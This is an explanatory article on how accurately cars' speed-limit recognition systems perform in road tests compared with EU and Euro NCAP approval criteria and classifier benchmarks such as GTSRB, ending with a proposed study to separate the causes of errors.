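A long motorway drive can keep the percentage of distance with the correct limit high despite many such mistakes. Suppose a car drives 60 kilometres on a motorway with one limit and 10 kilometres through villages with 20 changes, and gets five of the changes wrong for 200 metres each. It has the correct limit for 69 of 70 kilometres, or 98.6 percent of the distance, but gets only 16 of 21 limits right, or 76 percent. The driver is more likely to notice the five wrong limits than the long correct stretch, because drivers have to brake or accelerate when the limit changes.

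The published accounts don't give the number of changes, so nobody can calculate exact margins of error. If each car had encountered 500 independent changes, the margin for the MG would be about ±4 points, and the 16-point difference between it and the BMW would be far too large to be due to chance. Three cars can't represent the whole market, though Autocar reports that their systems are representative of 10 percent of those in new cars.

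Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three cars also displayed speed limits that don't exist in Britain. The testers saw 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph several times. A Thatcham engineer told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph and the BMW by much more, even though the BMW was wrong less often. If adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit, an error of that size can make the car brake or accelerate sharply.

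### What the official tests measure

The MG's 91.3 percent would be just enough to pass the European Union's distance-based test. The European Commission's regulation requires a car to determine the correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of a 400-kilometre drive, and for at least 80 percent of the distance on each of urban roads, country roads and motorways. Each road type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 percent of the distance must be driven in darkness. The manufacturer and the authorities agree on the route beforehand.

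These requirements apply only if the sign has no significant damage and no leaves, snow or dirt cover any part of it. The car must also have a clear view of the sign for at least a second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The rules therefore cover darkness but almost none of the other defects that testers simulate on GTSRB, so a car's approval is no evidence that its classifier can handle them.

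The road test also doesn't isolate the camera, because the car may use a map. A separate test checks sign reading more directly. Testers put up signs whose positions are missing from the car's map, and the car must display the right limit within two seconds of passing each one. The test requires only three different signs, and the manufacturer can submit documents for the remaining types. By the formula for tests without failures, three correct readings rule out only error rates above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The test can expose a system that doesn't work, but three signs are too few to estimate how often a working one fails.

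Euro NCAP, the organisation that awards safety stars to new cars, began counting speed limit changes in 2026. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires at least 2,000 kilometres of driving on public roads in three to five countries, at least a tenth of it at night. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) article *Euro NCAP* (2026), this is the first time the organisation has checked the accuracy of displayed limits outside the test track. American insurers are also planning a rating, described in a June draft, IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026).

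The protocol counts changes in the limit as events, and also changes in the display when the limit stays the same, so false alarms lower the score. A car can earn credit for correctly ignoring a sign that applies only in snow or only to lorries. But the score covers only the kinds of limit that the manufacturer claims the car can handle.

The pass mark for events seems to have fallen during drafting. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024) required more than 80 percent for both distance and events. The July 2026 version keeps this mark for distance but gives the one for events as "> 80 -10%", which apparently means 70 percent. The MG's 74.3 percent in Britain falls between the old and new marks for events. At least 60 percent of the distance in each country must be on highways, where limits change less often, so the distance requirement will probably remain easier to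 meet.

### From a cropped sign to the limit on the display

A car has to find a sign before it can read it, and at 200 metres a sign may cover only 10 by 10 pixels. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, the detector found 73 percent of the signs in single frames from drives chosen to be difficult, and 66 percent of its boxes were correct. Tracking signs from frame to frame raised these figures to 74 and 71 percent. Each wrong box gives the classifier a picture of something that isn't a sign. In the main evaluation, the complete system missed only 0.49 percent of signs, presumably because a car gets many chances to find each one.

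Detection also depends on where the training data come from. The same researchers trained their detector on a European collection and tested it on Qualcomm's worldwide collection, which was recorded with identical sensors. Without any camera fault or simulated defect, the detection score fell from 0.55 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on Qualcomm's own data raised it to 0.65.

Once the car has read a sign, it must determine whether the sign applies. A speed limit for a parallel road or another lane may be legible but irrelevant. The Qualcomm system checks whether the sign is within 100 metres, faces the car and stands near its lane, then uses another classifier to judge whether the content applies. Some of the impossible British limits may come from errors at this stage. For example, a classifier might correctly read a 5 mph sign at the entrance to a private car park, and the car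 would then display the wrong limit for the road it is on.

Many speed limits are not posted as numbers. The sign at the entrance to a German town shows the town's name, and the driver has to know this means 50 kilometres per hour. Other limits apply only when the road is wet or at certain times of day. The European Commission's regulation lets a system that can't evaluate such conditions assume the most common case, whereas Euro NCAP gives extra points for handling them correctly.

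Maps supply speed limits where there is no sign, and they can be out of date. According to Auto Express, Thatcham's engineer attributed some of the Tesla's errors to poor map data in the countryside and others to LED signs. LEDs often flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can capture them while they are off. None of the nine defects that Groß and colleagues simulated on GTSRB reproduces this flicker.

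Some errors are due to the road signs rather than the classifier, since no classifier can recognise a sign that is missing. The preamble to the EU regulation mentions missing, vandalised and wrongly placed signs, and asks member states to mark junctions and the ends of speed zones clearly.

### Why road failures need a cause

Suppose a car finds 98 percent of the signs, reads 99 percent of those correctly and is right 95 percent of the time about whether a sign applies. If these errors are independent, it displays the right limit for 0.98 · 0.99 · 0.95 = 92.2 percent of signs. A benchmark estimate of a 1 percent error rate for the classifier would be correct, but the car would still fail on 7.8 percent of signs. Halving the classifier's errors would raise the share of signs handled correctly only to 92.6 percent.

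A good map can have the opposite effect. If a classifier misreads 10 percent of signs and the map corrects nine out of ten of these errors, the display is wrong for only 1 percent of signs. A benchmark prediction of 10 percent would then seem far too high, although it was correct for the classifier.

The MG's failure at one change in four could therefore have occurred with almost any classifier. The car may have read every sign correctly and failed for other reasons, or it may have misread more than a quarter of the signs and used the map to correct some of the errors. The road tests show that drivers can't depend on the display, but they neither confirm nor refute a benchmark result for the classifier.

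### A study that would separate the causes

To test a benchmark's prediction, researchers would need access to the car's internal signals. They would note every sign and the legal speed limit on every stretch of a route, then record what each part of the system did as the car drove along it. They would then replay the recording on a computer, replacing the output of one part at a time with the correct answer.

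| Part of the system | What the car records | What the replay puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Boxes and track numbers | A hand-drawn box around every sign |
| Classification | Scores for every class in every frame | The true class |
| Relevance | Whether the sign applies to the car | The answer from the survey |
| Map | The stored limit | The legal limit on that day |

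If the display becomes correct when the replay supplies the true class, the classifier caused the error. Some errors will disappear only when two parts are corrected together, and the researchers should count these separately. They also have to replay the stretches where the display was correct, because the map may have hidden a misreading there.

Drawing the boxes by hand also means that the test includes signs the detector misses. Suppose the car passes 100 signs in heavy rain and the detector misses the 10 that are hardest to see. The classifier misreads 4 of the other 90, so its error rate appears to be 4.4 percent. If it would also have misread 6 of the missing 10, its error rate on all 100 signs is 10 percent. A benchmark of ready-made crops predicts the 10 percent, so the researchers have to compare the benchmark result with an error rate that covers every sign.

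They would then drive the same route in dry weather and in rain. From the dry drive they would take crops of every sign, add simulated rain to match the measured rainfall, and publish the classifier's predicted error rate before looking at the results of the wet drive. Because each sign appears in both real and simulated rain, the comparison can be quite precise. If the classifier misreads 3 percent of signs only in real rain and another 3 percent only in simulated rain, the margin of error on the difference with 2,000 independent signs is

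1.96 · √(0.06 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011

or about ±1.1 points. At the rate of the GTSRB recordings, 2,000 signs would take a little over eight hours of driving in each condition.

A carmaker could therefore afford the driving. Waiting for the weather would take longer, because collecting eight hours of fog or heavy snow on one route may take more than a winter. The carmaker would have to keep an unchanged copy of the classifier for the whole study, because an update halfway through would mean comparing one classifier's simulated errors with another's real errors.
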